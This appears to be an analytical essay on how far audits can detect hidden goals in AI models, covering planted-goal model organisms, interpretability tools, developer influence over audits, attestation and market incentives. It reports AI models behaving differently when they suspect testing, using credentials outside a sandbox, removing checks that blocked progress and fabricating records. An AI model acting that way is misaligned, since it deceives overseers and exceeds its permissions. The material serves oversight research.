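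Showing that both error rates are below 5% would require at least 59 planted models and 59 clean ones. Phase one of the UK game took 32 person-hours per model. At that pace, the 118 audits would take almost 3,800 hours, about two years of work for one person. Anthropic's human auditor spent two hours on five models, a pace at which the audits would take about 47 hours, plus the automated conversations. Making 59 planted models that differ enough to count as separate tests could be harder than auditing them.

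## Whether results on planted goals carry over

A miss rate measured on models with planted goals is useful to a buyer only if it also holds for the model on sale. Researchers usually plant behaviours by fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on a small, specialised dataset. If a commercial model has a hidden goal, it probably acquired it by accident while learning from hugely varied data.

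Most of the recent evidence suggests that accidental goals are harder to find than planted ones, at least with white-box tools. They could still be easier to find, because a model might admit to an accidental goal when asked, whereas AuditBench trained its models not to confess.

### Why narrow training leaves traces

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 planted models with the original models they came from. They ran both versions on 10,000 passages of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, and recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each passage. For each position j, they then calculated the average difference

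δ_j = average of (planted model's activation at j − original model's activation at j).

These averages often revealed the planted behaviour. They should have contained almost nothing about it if fine-tuning had changed the models only in relevant situations. One model had learned to love cats by training on sequences of numbers. When the researchers translated its average difference into words, the top candidates included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about cat coffee. Across the different kinds of planted model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words at the most revealing position were relevant to the fine-tuning.

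The researchers gave these readings to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. When the agent could also send five prompts to both versions of the model, it identified the broad topic for 91% of the models. Without any prompts, it did so for 82%. An agent without the readings identified the topic for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about baking cakes, a model can make better predictions by representing cakes all the time, whatever it is reading. To test this, they removed the trace from the planted model's activations h_planted by replacing it with the corresponding part of the original model's activations:

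h_new = P × h_original + (I − P) × h_planted,

where P picks out the part of an activation that lies along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. As they expected, the change made all three models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text. The third became slightly worse at this, but similar changes in unrelated directions had about the same effect.

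This explanation suggests that accidental goals would leave weaker traces. Commercial models learn from varied data, so representing one topic all the time would usually make their predictions worse. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, and only faint traces of training on moderately specialised material. The traces of planted false facts became much weaker when the researchers added one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the mark for naming the broad topic. A blog post about the same work, *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, explains that if unrelated data is present from the start, a constant bias is no longer the best solution for the model to learn. However, adding unrelated data also made one of the models absorb the false facts less well.

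The method also needs an original model for comparison. A developer could give auditors an earlier version of its model, but if that version already had the goal, the subtraction would remove much of the evidence.

### The same behaviour planted in seven ways

A planted behaviour might be easier to read in one model than another only because the first model shows it more often. AuditBench varied its training methods but didn't control for this. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) did, using 61 planted models built from two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cake baking, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters.

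The researchers used seven training methods. Three fine-tuned a finished model, one on conversations that showed the quirk, one on documents that described it, and one on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer showed it. Another three did the same but added an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh repeated the stage in which OLMo originally learned from pairs of answers, with some of the pairs changed to favour the quirk. This was possible because OLMo's developers have published its training data. The seventh method was meant to be more realistic, and it is closer to how a model might pick up a habit by accident.

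The researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On test prompts about military matters, for example, the OLMo models in the main comparison mentioned submarines 75% to 81% of the time. The researchers then applied four white-box techniques to each model: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens. The logit lens translates activations directly into words the model might write next, and the Jacobian lens corrects the logit lens for differences between layers.

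The results varied widely. For the OLMo submarine models, the logit lens gave relevant words a total probability of 69% after fine-tuning on conversations alone, but only 3% after the more realistic method. The model with the lower score mentioned submarines slightly more often, in 81% of its answers compared with 75%.

The researchers also tried distillation, in which a clean student model learns from the answers of a teacher with a planted quirk. They always built the student from a different original model than the teacher. The table shows how often an AI investigator that didn't know the quirk correctly identified it from the activation oracles' output.

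| How the model acquired the quirk | Average share of correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, realistic method only | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher fine-tuned on pairs of answers | 6.0% |
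| Distillation from a teacher trained with the realistic method | 4.8% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary planted models may be easy to read partly because their fine-tuning data has an unnatural style. A student distilled from such a model would not inherit that effect, because it learns from answers the teacher wrote in its normal style. But distillation doesn't make every kind of audit harder, since Prasanna and colleagues found that students of AuditBench models often confessed more readily than their teachers.

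This variation could affect how much a buyer learns from a passed audit. Suppose that 10% of models are misaligned, that an audit never raises a false alarm, and that it catches misaligned models as often as the investigator identified the quirks. A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to 6.1% if the audit catches 41.1% of misaligned models, but only to 9.0% if it catches 10.8%, in which case the buyer learns very little. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because identifying a quirk is not the same as deciding whether a model is misaligned.

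No simple rule predicts which models will be hard to read. With activation oracles and steering, the realistic method produced the lowest or second-lowest scores for every quirk, but this didn't hold with the logit lens for the preference for Italian food. Adding unrelated data substantially lowered the activation oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with the clear reduction that Minder and colleagues found. Changing the original model sometimes changed which training methods produced the most readable quirks. Shuffling the training data had much less effect, so the differences between methods probably weren't due to chance.

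The tools also depended heavily on having an original model for comparison. The submarine model that scored 69% on the logit lens scored about 0.001% when the researchers used only its own activations. A buyer should therefore ask whether the auditors had a clean original when they measured a published detection rate, and whether one exists for the model on sale.

The study's two original models are tiny by commercial standards, and none of the quirks is dangerous or resembles a long-term goal. The realistic method changed only one late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours introduced in earlier stages to be harder to detect, but they didn't test this.

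### What makes a planted model realistic

A training method can resemble ordinary training and still produce an odd model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that researchers should also check that the trained model shows the intended behaviour, keeps the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, and produces natural-looking reasoning and activations. They point to two cake-baking models from *The Model Organism Lottery* that showed the quirk equally often, although one answered ordinary questions normally and the other repeated itself.

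Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of the models from that study and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Realistic models may therefore not always be harder to audit, since a model that has lost much of its general knowledge can be harder to read than one that has kept it.

Wang and colleagues then built their own models from Llama 3.1 8B, each with a bias in answering medical questions. Some tended to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, some to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, and some to recommend low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor examined 163 models that reliably showed their bias. It saw ten biased answers at the start, so its task was easier than searching for a hidden goal from scratch.

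Here the link between realism and readability depended on the bias. Among models with the racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in those that had kept more medical knowledge (correlation 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those that had kept more conversational ability (correlation −0.40). These are only correlations, so a training method might preserve a model's abilities and separately make its bias easier to read. In that case, preserving the abilities some other way wouldn't help an auditor.

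The study also offers a cheap way to make planted models more like their originals. Researchers can average the two sets of weights,

W_new = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_planted,

where q is the share taken from the planted model. One model with the age bias chose the biased answer as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1. Lower values of q brought its medical accuracy and written reasoning closer to the original's, but at 0.6 or below the bias became too weak to meet the researchers' threshold.

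Researchers disagree about the other obvious remedy, mixing in unrelated data. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much as possible, but Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data without a specific reason. In all six of their comparisons, adding chat data made the models' written reasoning less natural, partly because the models copied its style. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are only proxies for realism and that researchers could produce models that score well on them without being realistic. The criteria compare a model that has a planted goal with the original model, and nobody has a collection of models with known accidental goals to compare it with.

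### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem of realism by studying behaviours that arose in ordinary training. They built an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which looks for odd behaviour and tests what causes it.

CHIVE starts with thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations between people and chatbots, and collects 30 answers to each from the model under study. An AI investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that another model can use to tell whether an answer shows the behaviour. To separate the real cause from plausible alternatives, the investigator tries about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, collecting 30 new answers for each and measuring how much the rate of the behaviour changes.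 A separate AI judge then checks how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the rate changed by at least 50 points in either direction, counted it as false if the rate changed by at most 15, and left out the cases in between. In the example of the misread code, renaming the two parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit counted as true.

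In Karvonen and colleagues' test of interpretability tools, the AI predictor estimated the probability that each of these claims was true, using either the conversation and the proposed edit alone or those plus up to five calls to one tool. The researchers scored it by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

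| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same with a second target model, with a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and with all 4,433 claims from before quality filtering. Allowing Claude Opus 4.8 more or fewer tool calls changed its score by no more than about 0.01. Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings and found none that helped.

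With the tools, the predictor was generally more likely to predict that an edit wouldn't change the behaviour. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did change the behaviour, and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. In one earlier run, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default settings of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had come up with a celebrity's name and that changing the default would not affect the lookup.

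Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether coming up with explanations requires tools. They took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a natural-language autoencoder to explain a model's behaviour, including the Russian answers. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six out of ten attempts. The autoencoder may still have helped the original researchers decide which guess to investigate, but CHIVE's results give little reason to expect it to do so reliably.

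### Two readings of the result

On a pessimistic reading, the tools work on planted models because fine-tuning leaves unusual traces, and they mostly fail on behaviour that arises naturally. Karvonen and colleagues give a reason to take this seriously. Auditors can often expose a model that is hiding a secret word by looking for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually something in the prompt, such as the names of two parameters, so nothing looks out of place and an auditor has to work out which of many ordinary concepts caused the behaviour.

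The opposing reading is that CHIVE doesn't test what an audit needs. The conversation wouldn't reveal a hidden goal, so the goal might stand out inside the model as a secret word does. None of the behaviours CHIVE studied is known to come from a hidden goal, and many are simple mistakes. The system also ignores behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of answers, which would exclude most backdoors. Predictors could only read the model's activations, whereas a real auditor could also change them and see what happens. The researchers had to forbid this because it would have come close to running the experiment whose result the predictors had to predict.

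Another possible defence is that the conversation alone already contained almost all the information the predictors could use. This is harder to accept, because a score of about 0.81 leaves plenty of room for improvement. But some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit, so nobody knows the best achievable score.

The second reading seems right about what CHIVE measures, so a buyer shouldn't treat its results as a miss rate for hidden goals. Karvonen and colleagues call the task a proxy, though they reasonably add that failure on questions with checkable answers is a bad sign for questions without them. But CHIVE's limits don't show that detection rates from planted models carry over. Szablewski and colleagues studied quirks that were absent from the conversation, as a hidden goal would be, and activation oracles still lost most of their success when the training became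 more realistic. A detection rate measured with one training method therefore mainly describes models trained that way.

Researchers could test the two readings with natural behaviours whose causes lie in the training data instead of the prompt. With an open model such as OLMo, they could remove the suspected examples, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour disappears. They could then ask auditors to identify the cause with and without white-box tools. If the tools didn't help, the pessimistic reading would be much stronger. If they did help, CHIVE's negative result would probably be due to its focus on causes visible in the prompt.

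To estimate a miss rate directly, researchers would need blind audits of models that had acquired unwanted goals by accident. When developers discover such a problem by other means and correct it, they could keep the faulty and corrected versions and give both to auditors who don't know which is which. If auditors caught 29 out of 29 independent faulty models, researchers could rule out a miss rate of 10% or more for problems of that kind, with 95% confidence. However, these audits would cover only goals that someone had already found, which are probably easier to detect than those everyone has missed.

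## Who controls the model, the test and the report

An audit's pass rates apply when auditors examine the right model, follow a fixed procedure and publish the result whatever it is, but a developer may control all three conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers who share non-public information with outside assessors can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

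Police keep a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled a piece of evidence, so that a court can tell whether someone swapped it. A buyer needs a similar record that runs from the model's weights to the audit report.

| Step | What the developer could do | Remedy | What the remedy proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model | Submit a different version | Publish a digital fingerprint of the weights before the audit | The auditors examined that exact file |
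| Granting access | Supply its own measurements | Let the auditor run the tools | The measurements are the auditor's |
| Choosing tools and settings | Pick the ones that give a pass | Register the analysis in advance | Nobody chose the settings to fit the result |
| Drawing conclusions | Leave out doubts | Ask a second team to attack the argument | The argument survived their attempt |
| Reporting | Publish only the passes | Log every audit before it starts | No logged result is missing |
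| Deploying | Sell a different model | Run the audit and the product on hardware that identifies the model | The buyer's replies come from the audited model |

### Which model the auditors examine

The fingerprint in the first row is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. A developer that publishes the hash therefore commits itself to one set of weights. Auditors can calculate the hash of the weights they receive and check that it matches, which confirms which model they have but not what its goals are.

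Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, three outside organisations tested the underlying model: the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR received an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. Testing a stronger version is a cautious way to audit what a model can do. An audit of goals has no equally cautious version to test, because later training could remove a goal or introduce one.

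Any update changes the model's hash, so a buyer of a frequently updated model may soon have no valid audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want audit findings to state their assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

### What the auditors can see

Developers commonly justify limits on outside access by citing trade secrets, privacy and security (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026, *Don't Trust the Process*). In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) closely examine seven laws and other governance frameworks, including the EU's AI Act. They conclude that, for at least some of its claims, each framework assumes more access than outside evaluators routinely get. An earlier California bill would have required a third party to assess safety.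 The state's eventual law, SB-53, dropped this requirement but still covers claims about catastrophic risk.

Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which linear probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The researchers needed the model's weights, its activations and a separate set of test data. Current rules don't let outside verifiers demand any of these. Seth and Sankarapu also cite the 2025 blind exercise at Anthropic, in which the teams with interpretability tools did better than the team without access to the data. That comparison can't show which kind of access made the difference. In AuditBench, white-box tools often failed to help.

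An auditor could examine the weights on the developer's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, one of the arrangements Brundage and colleagues suggest. The figures in the report would then be the auditor's own. By contrast, several passages that thezvi quotes from METR's published findings on Mythos 5.2 relay what Anthropic told METR about the model's performance on internal research tasks. Those passages are useful, but a buyer should give them about as much weight as a statement from Anthropic.

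### Who picks the tools and checks the argument

Auditors who pre-register a study write down their tools, settings, number of runs and pass threshold before they see any results. Mahale did this for the study of GPT-2 small. Pre-registration stops a developer from choosing whichever defensible analysis gives the result it wants. It doesn't ensure that the settings are good, and a developer that wrote the plan could have picked settings that rarely find anything.

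Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to define the criteria themselves. They also recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. The field is still far from removing the developer's influence. Of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues define, the first corresponds to the best current practice, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the third and fourth not yet feasible.

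A second team can check the reasoning as well as the measurements. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind had outsiders review one in which it argued that a model was unable to scheme, or secretly pursue its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers set out to prove that the system is *not* safe to deploy. To do this, they need the developer's exact claims, the arguments connecting them, and descriptions of the system and the environment it will operate in. The developer should also explain why it expects results on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real danger, to carry over to actual use.

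Reviewers can find a gap in an argument this way even without access to the model's weights, but they are much less likely to notice a test result that the developer left out.

### What private repeats do to a pass

Suppose a developer commissions the same audit three times in private and publishes a pass if it gets at least one. Let p be the probability of passing a single audit. If the audits' errors are independent, the probability of at least one pass in k audits is

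1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In the running example, p_A is 0.8 and p_M is 0.4. With three audits, an aligned model gets at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, and a misaligned model with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. A published pass is therefore only 1.27 times as likely for an aligned model as for a misaligned one, compared with twice as likely for a single audit. The last column of the table assumes, as before, that 10% of models are misaligned.

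| Private audits | Aligned model gets a pass | Misaligned model gets a pass | Odds in favour of alignment from a published pass | Chance of misalignment after a published pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 2.00 to 1 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 64.0% | 1.50 to 1 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 78.4% | 1.27 to 1 | 8.1% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 92.2% | 1.08 to 1 | 9.3% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 99.4% | 1.01 to 1 | 9.9% |

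After ten private audits, a published pass is almost worthless, even though every individual audit was honest and as accurate as advertised.

The missing results can matter more than the published one. If the buyer saw all three results, three passes would lower the chance of misalignment to 1.4%. With two passes and a fail it would be 7.7%, and with one pass and two fails it would rise to 33%. A developer with one pass and two fails could therefore advertise the pass even though its full record was evidence against its model.

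Repeating an identical audit may help a developer less than this, because the errors would not be independent from one run to the next. But the developer could make them more independent by changing the auditor, tools or settings each time.

Repeating audits in private also hurts developers who don't do it. A developer that commissioned one audit and passed can't easily prove that there were no others, so a suspicious buyer may discount its pass too. Such a developer would benefit from a public log in which the auditor records the hash of the model and the planned analysis before starting, then adds the result. An entry without a result would show that someone had abandoned an audit or withheld its outcome.

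The log can't include audits that nobody registers, such as those a developer runs on its own computers. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* uses the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to describe how firms influence which research takes place and who sees the results. Among other remedies, it proposes protecting people who report risk information, which could expose unregistered audits. Unregistered audits are harmless if the developer then submits the same model to one registered audit, because they don't change that audit's pass rates. But a developer might train a model to mislead the tools, and no log would reveal this.

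### Whether the audited model is the one on sale

A bank that receives replies over the internet can't calculate the hash of the model that produced them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a trusted execution environment, a sealed and encrypted part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. A chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software running inside.

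The developer sends encrypted weights to the sealed environment, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and data. Neither sees the other's files, so the developer keeps its weights secret and can't tailor the model to the questions. The environment runs the test and publishes the result in a public log, together with hashes of the model, the code and the data. When a customer later sends a prompt, another sealed environment checks that the model's hash matches the log before loading it. Each reply comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

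Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B with 500 prompts from each of three ordinary benchmarks. Running the model in the sealed environment cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as on a graphics processor, and was about 110 times slower, mostly because the sealed environment had to use ordinary processors. They expect the extra cost to fall to about five times with graphics processors that support sealed computing, though these can't yet handle models that need several processors.

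The system therefore works in principle but is far from ready for the largest commercial models. Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon. The prototype tested only what the model wrote. An auditor might be able to load interpretability tools as the test code, but tools that train additional copies of a large model would need much more memory and computing power than these benchmarks did.

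The memory limits created another gap because the researchers had to compress the model. The compressed version answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for a fuller version on the graphics processor. Their system can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, and they suggest that auditing the compressed version can then substitute for auditing the original. But for a claim about goals, someone would first have to show that compression doesn't hide or remove them.

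A product can also contain several models. Claude Fable 5.2 is the version of Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic sells widely, with stricter safeguards. According to Help Net Security, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests that those safeguards block, and Claude Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. A buyer of Fable 5.2 may thus receive replies from three models, and an audit of one doesn't cover the other two. An attestation attached to every reply would at least show which model wrote it.

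### How much of what developers publish can be checked

Most buyers will see only the published documents. Two studies presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, examined how far readers can verify the claims in such documents. One of them, Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and examined whether a reader could check each one using only the information released with it. Only 21% were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of how the developer ran the test, and lack of access to what a reader would need to repeat it.

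The sample is small. If it were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. Even at 33%, two thirds of the claims would be unverifiable.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from 68 model cards and 24 HELM reports. Model cards are short documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and HELM is a standard set of tests. Overall, 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

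These percentages measure different things. A report can present good evidence for a safety claim that outsiders still cannot retest. The studies cover safety and performance claims in general, so neither provides a figure for claims about goals. Developers could fix ambiguous wording and missing descriptions by writing better reports, but access is harder to provide, and interpretability evidence depends heavily on it.

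### Interpretability evidence in recent system cards

Anthropic publishes more interpretability evidence than most developers, though much of it concerns whether a model recognises a situation rather than what its goals are. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcripts of Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which puts the model through simulated scenarios. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for several internal states. A score of 6 or more meant the tools' output linked the state to a concrete choice the model made.

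*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of the system card on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more for awareness of being tested, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. Its main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a strong objection, because a buyer can't correct the behavioural results without knowing the direction of the error. For instance, Help Net Security reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. It also reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, so the large drop may partly reflect awareness of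 being tested.

Anthropic estimated how much awareness of being tested affected an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, by suppressing its internal representations of being tested. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, while most other results barely changed, according to passages quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The intervention mainly reduced how often the model mentioned being tested and reduced its unspoken awareness much less, so the small effect is only limited reassurance about how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

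An outsider with only a chat window couldn't rerun any of these analyses on a Claude model, because they would need the model's activations, the transcripts, the tools and the judge's instructions. Anthropic has released part of this for other models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their training code for natural-language autoencoders, along with trained versions for popular open models. Researchers elsewhere can use these to test the method, but not to check what Anthropic found inside Claude.

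Anthropic bases its broader claim about its models' goals on more than interpretability. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely" in its models. The report gives four reasons: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its assessment of them. Each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they are largely independent, but a single mistake in Anthropic's understanding of training could undermine several at once. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but this review is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

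Outside testing has so far supported other claims more directly than claims about a model's goals. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 cites external tests to support its conclusions about the model's ability to do AI research, but for misalignment it refers readers to Anthropic's own risk report. Anthropic also runs the automated behavioural audit, which its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes as the company's most comprehensive alignment test.

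Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how OpenAI measures alignment through its models' behaviour. The company runs fixed tests, observes its models during training and use, and gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. These agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. Such findings show that a model is disposed to cut corners, but not whether an internal representation of a goal produces this behaviour.

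OpenAI also cites a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that shows why the direction of the error matters. They tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed what the test measured, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions.

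The researchers caution that they could only approximately match tests to real situations. An outsider could try the test on any model OpenAI sells, but the comparison also requires the Codex records, which OpenAI holds.

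## When an imperfect audit could separate developers

Even if auditors examine the right model, follow a fixed procedure and publish every result, they will pass some misaligned models and fail some aligned ones. Buyers could still learn which models were aligned from developers' decisions to submit them, if developers of aligned models sought audits and other developers did not. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which different types of seller act differently. In a pooling equilibrium, all types act alike, so buyers learn nothing from their choices.

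A simple market model shows when each outcome is possible. Of 1,000 developers, 900 have an aligned AI model and 100 have a misaligned one. Each developer knows which it has. An audit costs the developer c = 60. As in the earlier examples, aligned models pass with probability p_A = 0.8 and misaligned ones with probability p_M = 0.4. Buyers pay 100 times the probability that a model is aligned, given what they have seen. They assume that any unaudited model is misaligned and pay nothing for it. These figures are illustrative.

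### Why separation fails if buyers merely update

Suppose only developers of aligned models submit them for audit. A fifth of these models fail, but buyers know that nobody else submits, so they conclude that every fail is a false alarm and pay 100 for failed models too. A developer with a misaligned model would then submit it as well, because it would collect 100 whatever the result and keep 40 after the fee. Submitting would therefore no longer separate the two kinds of developer.

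Changing the fee doesn't separate the two types of developer. As long as buyers pay 100 for every submitted model, both types gain the same amount from submitting, so both submit if the fee is below 100 and neither does if it is above 100.

If everyone submits, the chance of misalignment is 5.3% after a pass and 25% after a fail, as before, so buyers pay 94.7 for a model that passes and 75 for one that fails. Before the fee, the two types of developer can expect

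aligned: 0.8 × 94.7 + 0.2 × 75 = 90.8

misaligned: 0.4 × 94.7 + 0.6 × 75 = 82.9.

Both amounts are well above 60, so both types submit, which is a pooling equilibrium. Buyers still learn something from the results, but each developer spends 60 on an audit that earns only 7.9 more for an aligned model than for a misaligned one.

A fee between 82.9 and 100 would deter some developers from submitting misaligned models. At a fee of 90, about half of the developers with misaligned models submit them. But after paying that fee, developers of aligned models keep less than 5 of the roughly 95 that buyers pay them.

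The audit separates developers if p_A is exactly 1, meaning that aligned models always pass. Only misaligned models can then fail, so buyers pay nothing for a model that fails. A developer with a misaligned model expects to earn 40 from an audit that costs 60, so it doesn't submit the model, while a developer with an aligned model has 40 left after paying for the audit. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, about 29% of developers with misaligned models submit them, and if it exceeds about 4%, all of them do.

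False alarms therefore matter more here than they did for a buyer interpreting a single pass. Only the prospect of failing deters a developer with a misaligned model, and a failed audit does the developer little damage if aligned models often fail too.

Buyers would also need a reason to assume that unaudited models are misaligned, such as a regulator barring those models from certain uses. Suppose nobody commissions an audit and buyers pay 90 for every model, which is what an average one is worth to them. A perfect result could raise the price by only 10, so no developer would spend 60 to get one. This outcome is just as stable as the one in which every developer submits to an audit.

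### Paying only for a pass

Buyers could prevent the collapse by committing in advance to pay nothing for a failed model, whatever they come to believe about it. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) distinguishes such a mechanism, in which the result determines the decision and nobody can reconsider it, from a test, in which a separate decision-maker sees the result and then decides what to do.

Let W be the payment for a pass and F a penalty for failing. A developer whose model passes with probability p expects to gain

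p × W − (1 − p) × F − c.

For separation, this must be at least zero for aligned models and at most zero for misaligned ones, so the fee has to satisfy

p_M × W − (1 − p_M) × F ≤ c ≤ p_A × W − (1 − p_A) × F.

If W is 100 and there is no penalty, any fee from 40 to 80 separates the two kinds of developer. At a fee of 60, a developer with an aligned model expects to gain 20, and one with a misaligned model expects to lose 20. Only developers with aligned models submit them, so the chance that a model with a pass is misaligned falls to zero, compared with 5.3% when everyone submits. The audit is no more accurate, but developers now use what they know about their own models to decide whether to take it.

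The width of the range is (p_A − p_M) × (W + F), so a more discriminating audit or a larger penalty widens it.

| Penalty for failing | Lowest fee that deters misaligned developers | Highest fee that aligned developers will pay | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 50 | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| 100 | −20 | 60 | 80 |
| 150 | −50 | 50 | 100 |

A negative figure means that even a free audit would deter them. But the penalty also lowers the highest fee that developers of aligned models will pay, because they sometimes fail the audit too. At a penalty of 150, no developer would pay 60 for an audit.

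The penalty for failing an audit must rise with the reward for passing. If a pass is worth 1,000 and an audit costs 60, both types of developer submit unless the penalty is at least 567. Developers of aligned models would still submit with a penalty of up to 3,700. Without a penalty, the fee would have to rise to at least 400 to separate the two types. An audit that separates developers in a small market may therefore fail to do so in a large one, where a pass is worth more.

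Buyers would also find the commitment hard to keep. If separation works, buyers know that all 180 models that fail are aligned, so each buyer would like to make an exception and use one. If developers expect such exceptions, those with misaligned models will start submitting them again.

A single bank can't solve this problem by binding itself, because a developer whose model fails can sell it to someone else. If other buyers would pay more than 33 for a failed model, a developer with a misaligned model expects at least 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 33, or about 60, and submits it for audit. A regulator that controls access to the whole market is better able to make failure costly.

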